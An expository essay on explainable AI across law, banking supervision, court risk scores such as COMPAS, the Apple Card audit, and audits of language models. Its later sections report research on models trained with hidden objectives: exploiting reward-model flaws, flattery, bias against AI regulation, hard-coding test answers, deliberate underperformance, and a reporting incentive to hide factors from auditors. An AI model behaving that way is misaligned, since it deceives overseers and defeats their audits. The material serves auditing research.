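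The guidance also distinguishes explanations of a process from those of an outcome. For fairness, a process explanation covers how a company tested its model for bias, while an outcome explanation covers whether the model treated an applicant like similar people. A company could write excellent process explanations of all six types without examining how the model scored her, so she would still need to ask about the outcome.

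This guidance predates a change in UK law. On 5 February 2026, new provisions replaced the old Article 22 and now permit most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The ICO (2026) consulted on updated guidance about automated decision-making from 31 March to 29 May 2026.

### What bank supervisors need

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want explanations because they need to know whether a bank understands the risks of its models, including the risk that a credit model will fail when the economy changes. This demand is technical even though it comes from an institution, because the explanation helps only if it accurately describes the model.

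In *Managing Explanations*, published by the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that existing rules for managing model risk seldom mention explainability. The rules still imply it, because a bank can hardly document, validate and monitor a model that it doesn't understand. Advanced AI models make these tasks harder, and methods such as SHAP and LIME offer limited help because their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable.

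The paper suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards such as closer monitoring and human oversight. Supervisors could be stricter when a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They might then limit complex models to certain types of loan, or set a minimum for the calculated capital.

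A capital minimum protects a bank from some errors in its model even if nobody understands them. Extra capital would help keep the bank solvent if the model misjudged thousands of borrowers. CK has no equivalent protection, and a person wrongly refused a contract would still need grounds to challenge the decision. A supervisor could reasonably approve a model whose individual decisions the bank cannot explain well enough to satisfy the GDPR.

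### "Bait and switch"

Some critics doubt that the usual explanation methods can deliver what these laws promise. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that people are promised the reasons for an automated decision, but when a company can't get those reasons from its model, it uses a post-hoc method to produce something that looks like them.

Many explanation methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, then present the simple model's rules as the explanation, even though the simple model did not make the decision. Babic and Cohen call such methods "insincere-by-design" and argue that their explanations often fail to help people plan what to do next, reveal the actual reasons for the decision, or support moral or legal judgements such as blame. They prefer *interpretable* models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly.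 They accept that these may be less accurate, and think society should face this trade-off openly instead of hiding it behind explanations.

The bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani supports the second complaint, since some of its explanations concealed the model's use of race and gender. The argument is less convincing against counterfactuals. The ten-month figure in the warehouse case comes from the model that made the decision, and the applicant can use it to plan, at least until the company changes the model. The figure doesn't show the model's internal steps, though, and it gives her little basis for blaming anyone. To assign blame, she needs to know who chose to penalise gaps in employment and why, which even an interpretable model would not show.

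The trade-off may also be smaller than Babic and Cohen fear. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares their distrust of post-hoc explanations but disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Rudin found that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on data with well-defined features, such as a person's credit history. This makes it harder for a lender to defend a model it can't explain. The finding is less relevant to images or long texts, where neural networks have a clearer advantage.

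After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, lawyers could also use Babic and Cohen's criticism to strengthen the right to an explanation. If a company sends a customer the rules of a substitute model, she can argue that these are not the principles "actually applied". A court might accept the rules as a reasonable summary or reject them as a description of the wrong model. Either way, the dispute would be about whether the company had complied, and the company might have to show how closely the substitute matches the original.

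### Is the European right a fiction?

Two papers from 2026 criticise how explanation methods relate to European law. According to a SmarterArticles essay, Górski argues that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". The essay also describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber of research meant to connect law with explainable AI, and reports that most of this research fails to do so.

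CK's experience gives some support to the claim that the right to an explanation is a fiction. She had that right, a regulator that took her side and a final court decision, and the company still told her nothing more. Even a company that complies with the law may not help its customer. A bank could send her a correct SHAP value for every input, clearly describe what each one means, and still leave her unable to say whether the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* made a similar point about the evidence people need for an appeal.

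Part of the problem is that the law does not specify what would make an explanation true. "The procedure and principles actually applied" could refer to the model's steps, the factors that contributed most or the changes that would have reversed the decision. Shanklin and colleagues found a similar gap in the US requirement to give "principal reasons", and their remedy would work here too. Regulators could state which facts about the model an explanation must convey for a given purpose, and researchers could then test whether a method conveys them. Most existing research does not connect requirements to tests in this way, but that does not show it is impossible.

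An explanation can be useful even if its recipient can't test it against the model. Companies that have to explain a decision put claims on record, and other people can compare those claims with what happened. The Vienna court found the contradiction in CK's case before it had the formula, just by comparing her very good credit rating with the refusal of a ten-euro phone contract.

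## Explaining AI-assisted court decisions

The court in CK's case examined somebody else's automated decision, but courts now also use AI in their own work. Judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and some US courts consult software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), AI is spreading through the UK justice system faster than independent evidence about its effects on the people involved.

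### Imagining an unfavourable ruling

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announces the results of a 2026 experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation. Another read how the AI worked, and a third read how it had reached its recommendation. All the ratings are averages on seven-point scales:

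| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The effects are large, but the announcement's title overstates them. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, explanations raised cognitive trust from clear distrust to roughly neutral and left affective trust below the midpoint of 4. The average participant still leaned toward appealing.

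The researchers attribute the increase in trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This suggests a social demand, since participants may have valued the explanation as a sign that the court took them seriously, apart from anything they learned about the AI. But the researchers varied the explanation, not how respected participants felt, so the percentages depend on the correlation between participants' ratings of respect and trust. People who trust a court for other reasons may also say that it respected them.

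Respect may matter less to people comparing an AI judge with a human one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair, but that a hearing and a more interpretable ruling both narrowed the gap. People seemed to consider human judges fairer mainly because they thought humans were more accurate and thorough, and less because they thought humans would listen better.

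Neither result shows that explanations help people recognise a bad ruling. The Dublin announcement describes three versions of the explanation but doesn't mention varying whether the ruling was correct. The participants were imagining the case, so they had nothing to check the explanation against. Because no group received a placebic explanation, some of the effect may have come from receiving an explanation, regardless of its content.

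### Which appeals disappear?

Courts find their mistakes through appeals. A fall in appeals saves time and money, but it is good news only if the people who gave up had no good grounds to appeal.

Let $w$ be the share of rulings that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of people with wrong rulings who appeal, and $a_r$ the share of people with right rulings who appeal. The overall rate is

$$a = w\,a_w + (1 - w)\,a_r$$

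An explanation can lower $a$ in very different ways. Suppose that 1,000 people lose in court and 200 of the rulings are wrong. The table compares three imaginary explanations, each of which cuts the number of appeals from 600 to 450:

| Explanation | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 480 |
| One that reveals mistakes | 160 | 290 |
| One that reassures everybody equally | 90 | 360 |
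| One that hides mistakes | 40 | 410 |

Forty more people challenge a wrong ruling when the explanation reveals mistakes, but an explanation that hides them leads 80 people to give up a justified appeal. All three would score the same in a survey that recorded only the overall rate. The people who gave up a justified appeal might even report that the court had treated them with respect.

The Dublin figures suggest which row is closest. Explaining how the AI works in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 for explaining how it reached its recommendation. But the general explanation would be much the same for every litigant, so they could hardly use it to tell whether the AI had made a mistake in their own case. Most of the effect therefore looks like general reassurance. An experiment could test this by giving half the participants a ruling with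 a mistake in it and checking whether the explanation made them more likely to appeal.

Satisfaction with the procedure still matters. The Justice Speakers Institute points out that procedural justice is different from accuracy, and that people judge the legitimacy of a legal outcome mainly by how the process treated them. It also says that defendants must have a real opportunity to contest an algorithm's result. An explanation that makes people feel heard but doesn't show them what they could contest meets only part of that requirement.

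### When the user is a police officer

A judge, unlike a litigant, needs an explanation to decide how far to rely on the AI before she rules. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, ran an experiment on a similar situation in policing, asking 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience to decide where to send patrols.

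In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked one of the marked places on a map, saw which place an AI assistant recommended, and made a final choice. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw an explanation as text, a visual display, or both. The explanations gave a confidence score, the weight of factors such as past crime and the weather, and a similar case from police records.

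None of these explanations made people better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the other participants in three. Participants would have been right four times by always following the AI and five times by always following the notes.

However, the experiment's design gave explanations little chance to help. Instead of using a real AI, the researchers wrote the explanations from templates and decided in advance when the assistant would be right. They also rated how trustworthy it was in each round. The assistant was right in two of the four rounds where they rated it highly and in two of the four where they didn't, so a participant who agreed with every rating would have been no better at spotting its mistakes. The notes were a better guide, since they were right in all four rounds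 that the researchers gave a high rating for human expertise. The experiment is good evidence that detailed explanations don't automatically improve decisions, but weak evidence about whether explanations help when they contain signs of an error.

The officers who saw text and visuals together trusted the assistant more than the others did, averaging 61 against 41 on a scale from −100 to 100. However, there were only 12 officers spread over four versions, so this comparison involves only a handful of people. Among the 180 other participants, the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to trust, although they found the visual and combined versions more useful than no explanation.

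The written comments help explain why people didn't use the explanations to check the AI. Half the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation, and Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that they used it to confirm what they already thought. Twelve of the other participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they did what the AI recommended. One officer wrote that "you cannot train a system to do policing". Answering that objection would require a justification for using the assistant at all, which no account of how it weighed the weather could provide.

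### Eric Loomis's risk score

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal record and an interview. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he explained the sentence of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

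Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he couldn't check the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its method secret. Neither he nor the judge knew how COMPAS weighted his answers. Loomis wanted a true account of the calculation so that he could challenge his sentence, which made this a technical demand with a social purpose.

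In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he had seen the questions and answers behind his scores and could have corrected any errors in them. *Procedural Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (Strzępek, 2026) analyses the judgment as a test of the duty to state reasons, which is meant to prevent the arbitrary use of power.

Checking the answers entered into a risk-scoring program is a poor substitute for checking how it calculates the score. Rudin describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was refused parole after an error in his COMPAS score. He could identify the error, but he had little chance of proving how much it mattered without knowing the weights. If the program had instead given a correct answer an absurd weight, he could not have identified the problem at all. Rudin also found that a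 few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Florida, so a court does not need a secret model to get that accuracy.

The Wisconsin court attached conditions to the use of COMPAS scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Reports with the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. But the warnings give no guidance on how much to discount a score of "high", and a judge who has read them may well not discount it at all.

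The court also relied on a counterfactual self-explanation from the sentencing judge, who had said at a later hearing that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the scores. Engineers could test such a statement about a model by deleting the scores from its input and running it again, but nobody could test the judge's statement this way.

### The double-standard argument

The judge's statement bears on a general argument against demanding too much from AI explanations. It has three premises, of which defenders usually spell out the first two:

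1. The reasons people give for their decisions often miss what caused those decisions.
2. Courts, employers and other institutions accept those reasons anyway.
3. No difference between people and AI systems justifies asking more of AI systems.

An AI system's explanation would then not have to describe its internal processes any more accurately than a person's stated reasons describe what happened in her brain.

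The first premise has experimental support. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations don't observe the causes of their choices, but offer a plausible theory of what would make somebody choose, much as an outsider would.

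In an experiment on *choice blindness*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases they defended a choice they hadn't made, and some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

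Writing a judgment differs from choosing stockings because a judge has heard arguments, knows that others will check her reasons, and may change her mind when she finds that she can't defend a conclusion. The best-known evidence about judges is also disputed. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that Israeli judges granted about 65% of requests, mostly for parole, at the start of a session and almost none at its end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. If hunger affected these decisions, the written rulings would not mention it. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last. The first premise is plausible for judges, but the experiments don't show how often it holds.

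The second premise needs a qualification, because courts sometimes examine whether the stated reasons for a decision were the real ones. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court considered why prosecutors in Georgia had removed every eligible Black candidate from the jury in a murder trial. The prosecutors had given reasons unrelated to race, and the state courts had believed them. But the prosecution's notes, with the names of Black candidates highlighted in green, contradicted those reasons, and the Court ruled 7–1 for the defendant. When discrimination is suspected, institutions care about what caused a decision and use whatever evidence they can get.

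### Should AI meet a higher standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) accepts that explanations matter but argues that some proposals for regulating AI set a standard no human decision-maker could meet, perhaps because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Zerilli and colleagues argue that when someone has to justify an action, the appropriate explanation refers to what she believed and wanted, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. Judges, for example, aren't asked to explain their rulings with brain scans. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be explained in a similar way, which they consider preferable to describing a system's "architectural innards".

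Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations, and they discuss what this means for automated transport. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. People would accept that explanation from a human driver, but an engineer needs to know more about the car, because every car with the same software could make the same mistake and because she can look for the fault.

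A badly chosen weight in a court's risk score affects every defendant it scores, while one judge's strange habit affects only the people who appear before her. Researchers can also inspect a model in ways that would be wrong with a person, as Barez and colleagues argued about reasoning traces. If an account of a model's internals would reveal a fault and can be produced with reasonable effort, the fact that people can't provide such an account of themselves is a weak reason not to ask for it.

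This reply doesn't justify a higher standard for every purpose. A litigant who wants to know whether the AI relied on an old conviction may need only a test of its input-output behaviour. The higher standard is most appropriate for people who build, buy or audit the system.

The double-standard argument also does not support the secrecy in *Loomis*. A probation officer who told the court that Loomis was high risk could expect questions about how she reached that view, and few courts would accept the answer that her method was confidential. The court held the program to a lower standard than a person would have faced, so applying the same standard to both would have helped Loomis.

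### Reasons that commit a court

Another objection is that judges give reasons to justify their decisions, whereas the argument treats those reasons as unreliable reports of what caused the decisions. When a judge writes that she is imposing six years because the defendant endangered the public, an appeal court asks whether the law allows her to consider the danger and whether the evidence supports her. It doesn't usually ask whether that thought caused the sentence. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the court can overturn the sentence, even if she described her own thinking correctly.

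Stated reasons also constrain later decisions. A higher court's reasoning binds the courts below it when similar facts come up again. A trial judge who gives a light sentence because of a defendant's age can expect the next young defendant's lawyer to cite that reasoning. When the court accepts her reasons, it makes a commitment that others can hold it to, which is valuable whether or not she correctly identified what led her to the decision.

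An AI model's explanation doesn't by itself commit anyone in this way. Suppose a language model recommends prison and explains that the defendant missed two court dates. It could still recommend probation for the next defendant with the same record, and the defendant can't appeal against the model. If the explanation also misstates why the model recommended prison, it is neither a commitment nor a description. The second premise therefore doesn't support the argument's conclusion. Institutions may accept judges' unreliable accounts of what caused their decisions because those accounts also serve as binding reasons, which a model's explanation doesn't do by itself.

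A judge could supply the commitment, though, by adopting the model's draft as her own and signing it. An appeal court could then examine the reasons in the usual way, and it would make little difference whether she or the model wrote them. The objection therefore supports requiring a person with authority to take responsibility for the reasons, but it doesn't show that this person needs to know the model's internals. She does need to know something about the model if she relies on its conclusion. Escott, a legal researcher in Canada, argues that a decision-maker who can't explain a rationale because it came from an opaque tool fundamentally undermines the right to procedural fairness. If a judge relied on a model's score and then composed and signed reasons to fit it, she would formally satisfy the rule, but the defendant would have to appeal against reasons that hadn't led to the decision.

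### Does a model have reasons?

Zerilli and colleagues' proposal assumes that something about an AI model corresponds to a person's reasons. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that the usual explanation methods don't supply any such thing. Graff focuses on *motivating reasons*, the considerations on which someone bases a decision, and is responding to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, who have explicitly defended the opposite view.

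Graff considers two families of theories about what it means to explain a decision by someone's reasons. According to the first, the explanation identifies states of the decision-maker that cause the decision or dispose her towards it. But a judge's low blood sugar might cause a harsh sentence without being her reason for it, because she doesn't regard it as counting in favour of the sentence. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to regarding anything as counting in favour of an output.

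According to the second family of theories, a reason explanation interprets the decision so that it makes sense from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives such an explanation should be able to accurately answer further questions about why something mattered to her. The decision-maker must also have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise. Graff argues that neither black-box models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions.

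SHAP might attribute the largest part of a defendant's risk score to his four earlier arrests. If asked why arrests should count towards a longer sentence, a judge could say that the public needs protection, and the defendant's lawyer could reply that his client lives where the police arrest people for very little. SHAP can only show how much other factors contributed to the score. Graff concludes that it is better to think of such results as causal explanations, and that calling them reasons could create false expectations and encourage people to rely on the model too much.

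The argument is harder to apply to language models, which will answer any number of questions about why something matters. Those answers would still have to meet Graff's requirement of accuracy. An answer about protecting the public is accurate only if the model has some such concern and that concern affected the output, which the answer alone can't establish. Someone who thinks that having a concern is just having a stable pattern of behaviour could reply that a sufficiently consistent model meets the requirement. On that view the question is partly empirical, and experiments that test whether a model's stated principles predict its next answer are relevant.

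If Graff is right about the systems that courts use now, the reasons for a sentence have to come from people. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) criticise current explanation methods for concentrating on description and argue that people subject to an AI system's decisions also need justifications. In court, the software could show what caused the score, and the judge could say why the facts behind it justify the sentence.

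But the judge can't do her part properly without the causal account. Suppose she writes that she gave some weight to a high COMPAS score because it reflects the defendant's long record of violence. The law may allow her to consider a record of violence, and an appeal court could review that reason. She had no way to check, however, whether the score reflects that record, or instead his age and his answers about his friends.

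## Two audits: Apple Card lending and a language model with a hidden objective

A judge who receives a risk score usually has to rule without examining the software behind it. Auditors have more time and often more access. They can compare thousands of decisions, run their own tests and sometimes look inside the model, so they depend less on anyone's explanation. How much an explanation still helps them depends on whether they already know what they are looking for. They did when New York's financial regulator investigated Apple Card, but not when researchers at Anthropic asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a language model.

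### The complaints about Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card in August 2019. Apple promoted the card, while the bank decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November, the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where most property acquired during a marriage is legally shared. He blamed sex discrimination, and said that a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm or the difference in limits.

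Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, though they had no separate accounts or assets. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes his complaint, "Hard to get to a human for a correction". Within days, the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months to appeal.

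Neither the agent's failure to explain the limits nor the decision to raise them established whether the bank had treated women worse. Suddenly raising the limits without giving a reason can look like an admission, but a bank might also do it only to stop bad publicity.

### What the regulator tested

The *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how New York State's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, tried to settle the question. The department's investigators read several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies and interviewed customers who had complained. They also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

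They looked for both kinds of discrimination that the law recognised. For disparate treatment, they searched for any policy that gave women lower limits, or any sign that the bank deliberately judged women and men by different standards, and found neither. For disparate impact, they applied regression analysis to the lending data. The Department didn't publish its equations, but a simple regression for this purpose has the form

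$$L_i = a + b\,w_i + c_1 x_{i1} + \dots + c_k x_{ik} + e_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the credit limit of applicant $i$, and $w_i$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The $x$ terms are credit characteristics such as income and missed payments, and $e_i$ is the part of the limit that the other terms don't explain. The analysis finds the values of $a$, $b$ and the $c$ terms that best fit the data. If $b$ is −500, women's limits are on average $500 lower than those of men with the same credit characteristics. If $b$ is close to zero, there is no such gap.

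The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the data showed no violation of fair lending laws.

Women and men could still have received different limits on average. Suppose that men more often have a mortgage in their own name and the bank gives higher limits to people with mortgages. Women would then get lower limits, but the regression would attribute the gap to mortgages and leave $b$ at zero. The Department found such differences among the couples who complained. In some, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, and in others, one spouse had several credit cards while the other had one.

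The Department considered these differences lawful grounds for different limits. It also acknowledged that credit histories reflect past discrimination, and that lenders can therefore perpetuate inequality while obeying the law. The regression gives someone who objects to that inequality no reason to stop objecting.

The published account is also hard for outsiders to check, because the Department did not give an estimate of any remaining gap, list the characteristics it held constant, or say how it had identified applicants' sex. With 400,000 applicants, it could probably have detected even a small average gap. But an average can conceal unfair treatment of a small group, such as widows whose credit cards had all been in their husbands' names. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proposes explaining individual decisions for this reason, and argues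 that such explanations can reveal stand-ins for sex or race that aggregate statistics miss.

### Reasons for the regulator, but not for customers

The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case, the bank identified factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. None of these factors was unlawful, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy.

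By themselves, these explanations would have been weak evidence. Suppose a man and a woman have identical files, each showing 60% of available credit in use, and a bank offers him a limit of $10,000 and her $2,000. The bank could truthfully tell each of them that high utilization had lowered the limit. Only someone who compares the two cases can see the discrimination, and the regression made that kind of comparison across the whole group of applicants.

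The bank could explain these decisions to the regulator, which makes its failure to explain them to customers harder to excuse. According to the Department, the federal duty to explain a refusal of credit didn't cover low credit limits. The Department still criticised the bank, which had been under pressure to launch the card by a set date and seemed unprepared for limits that would surprise people. A quicker review of credit terms would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment". Banking Dive reported the finding that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the bank's fairness.

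Many complainants also wrongly believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to equal credit terms. An agent who told a customer that her own credit history contained one card and no mortgage could have corrected that belief and given her something to dispute. The lack of such explanations added to the suspicion of discrimination. Providing them would have met a social demand and might have greatly reduced that suspicion, but a bank that did discriminate could have had equally well-prepared agents. The finding that cleared the bank rested mainly on its lending data.

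The two companies later published advice on how to qualify for the card. In June 2020, they also started a programme that gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying down card debt. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for a card. Such instructions are useful explanations for applicants, but they don't show whether the bank treated women and men alike.

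### Four teams and a hidden objective

The New York investigators started with a specific accusation, but the auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) had none. The researchers trained a language model to pursue an undisclosed objective, then asked four teams to investigate it for worrying behaviour and its causes.

The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and developers worry that a language model will learn to exploit those flaws instead of giving good answers. The model in this experiment had been led to expect that reward models score certain features highly, and it had learned to include those features whether or not users wanted them. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

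Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not. Between them, the successful teams used behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to label.

These methods provide different kinds of evidence. Behavioural tests can show that the model puts chocolate in a soup, but a strange recipe could have many causes. Features related to reward models would suggest where to look for the cause. Training documents about the flaws of reward models could then help a team recognise that several seemingly unrelated oddities come from the same objective.

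The result doesn't prove that auditors need access to a model's internals. The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and its members were different people. Training data are a record of how developers made the model, not part of its internals, and they might have been enough without the weights. Four teams are too few to separate these explanations.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

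Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the auditor, as an earlier study had done with the model from the four-team experiment. They also gave the agent many more models to investigate, training 56 in all, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models seldom disclosed these behaviours when asked, so an auditor couldn't rely on their self-explanations.

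The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and repeated each investigation 16 times. At the end, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if a language model judged that any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
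|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many different pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of many different conversations | 53.2% |
| The model continues many answers whose opening words it did not choose | 51.6% |
| A change to the activations intended to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used only inputs and outputs. For each, a second language model supplied a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

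The five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models. On the hardest quarter, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results show that an auditor can succeed without access to a model's internals, but not that such access is unnecessary. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors limited to inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The type of fault probably matters. A model that flatters everyone does so in ordinary conversation, but a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

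The benchmark is also limited because its main results come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers warn that behaviours they implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge on their own. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a regulator could hardly act on a report of ten possible faults if nine of them didn't exist.

### Clues and false leads

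One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulating AI in particular.

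The agent got its hypothesis of bias from the features, and the model's answers to further questions supported it. The features alone didn't establish the bias, because a neutral model would presumably also have features about AI regulation. The agent could also reach the hypothesis without the model's internals, since two of the tools that used only inputs and outputs led it to the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

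Other clues did not help the agents. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. They also failed to identify a model that became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The agents had summaries that directly described its growing enthusiasm, but mistook it for flattery.

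The change intended to make answers more honest hindered the agents. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. An auditor can check such a report by looking for the behaviour it describes, but checking false reports leaves less time to find the real fault.

### When the audited party chooses the explanation

Explanations are even less trustworthy when they come from a company with something to lose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones. A developer debugging her own model has every reason to choose the most informative explanation, but a bank facing a discrimination claim has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to contest.

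The bank wouldn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues point out that a complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason, only different summaries of how the output depends on the input. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the group of people with whom it compares the applicant. It also chose the model, and models that make similar predictions can have different explanations.

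The paper shows how wide this choice can be:

- Four methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. SHAP attributed a large share to the first of 12 inputs, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth.
- For a common dataset about credit risk, a typical opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.
- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
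- SHAP's explanations of a 96% accurate model for breast cancer were hard to distinguish from its explanations of a version that had learned from random labels.

An auditor may be unable to show that the company chose the wrong explanation, especially since the usual measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. She can check whether an explanation has any connection to the model, but only if she can run the model on inputs of her choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that she then no longer needs the explanation. She can test directly whether, for example, the model approves equally qualified women and men at the same rate.

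The Apple Card investigation supports their argument. The Department collected the bank's explanations but based its conclusion about disparate impact on its own analysis of the decisions. An auditor has to test the audited party's explanations before relying on them.

### Testing what the explanation leaves out

Testing only what an explanation mentions can make matters worse. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. An auditor can check a reported factor by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. Each check costs money, so she might concentrate on the factors that the model reports as important.

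Let $p_j$ be the influence that the model reports for factor $j$, and $\Delta_j$ the true share of replacements that change the answer. If the auditor checks factor $j$ with probability $\sigma_j$, using $n$ replacements, and the penalty is the squared difference between the report and her measurement, the expected penalty is

$$\sum_j \sigma_j\left[(p_j-\Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right]$$

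The fraction is the penalty for measurement error, which even a truthful report incurs. Suppose two factors each change the answer in half of all replacements, and the auditor checks one of them with three replacements. She can measure a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not the true value of 1/2, so a truthful report receives an average penalty of 0.083. If she checks only factors reported as important, a report that nothing mattered receives a penalty of 0, because she checks nothing.

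Zhang and colleagues show that this incentive to hide factors disappears if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report. The auditor can also reserve some of her checks for randomly chosen factors and let the report guide the rest. In the example, a truthful report does better than total silence once she reserves more than a quarter of her checks for random factors. With nine replacements per check instead of three, a tenth is enough because the measurements are more accurate.

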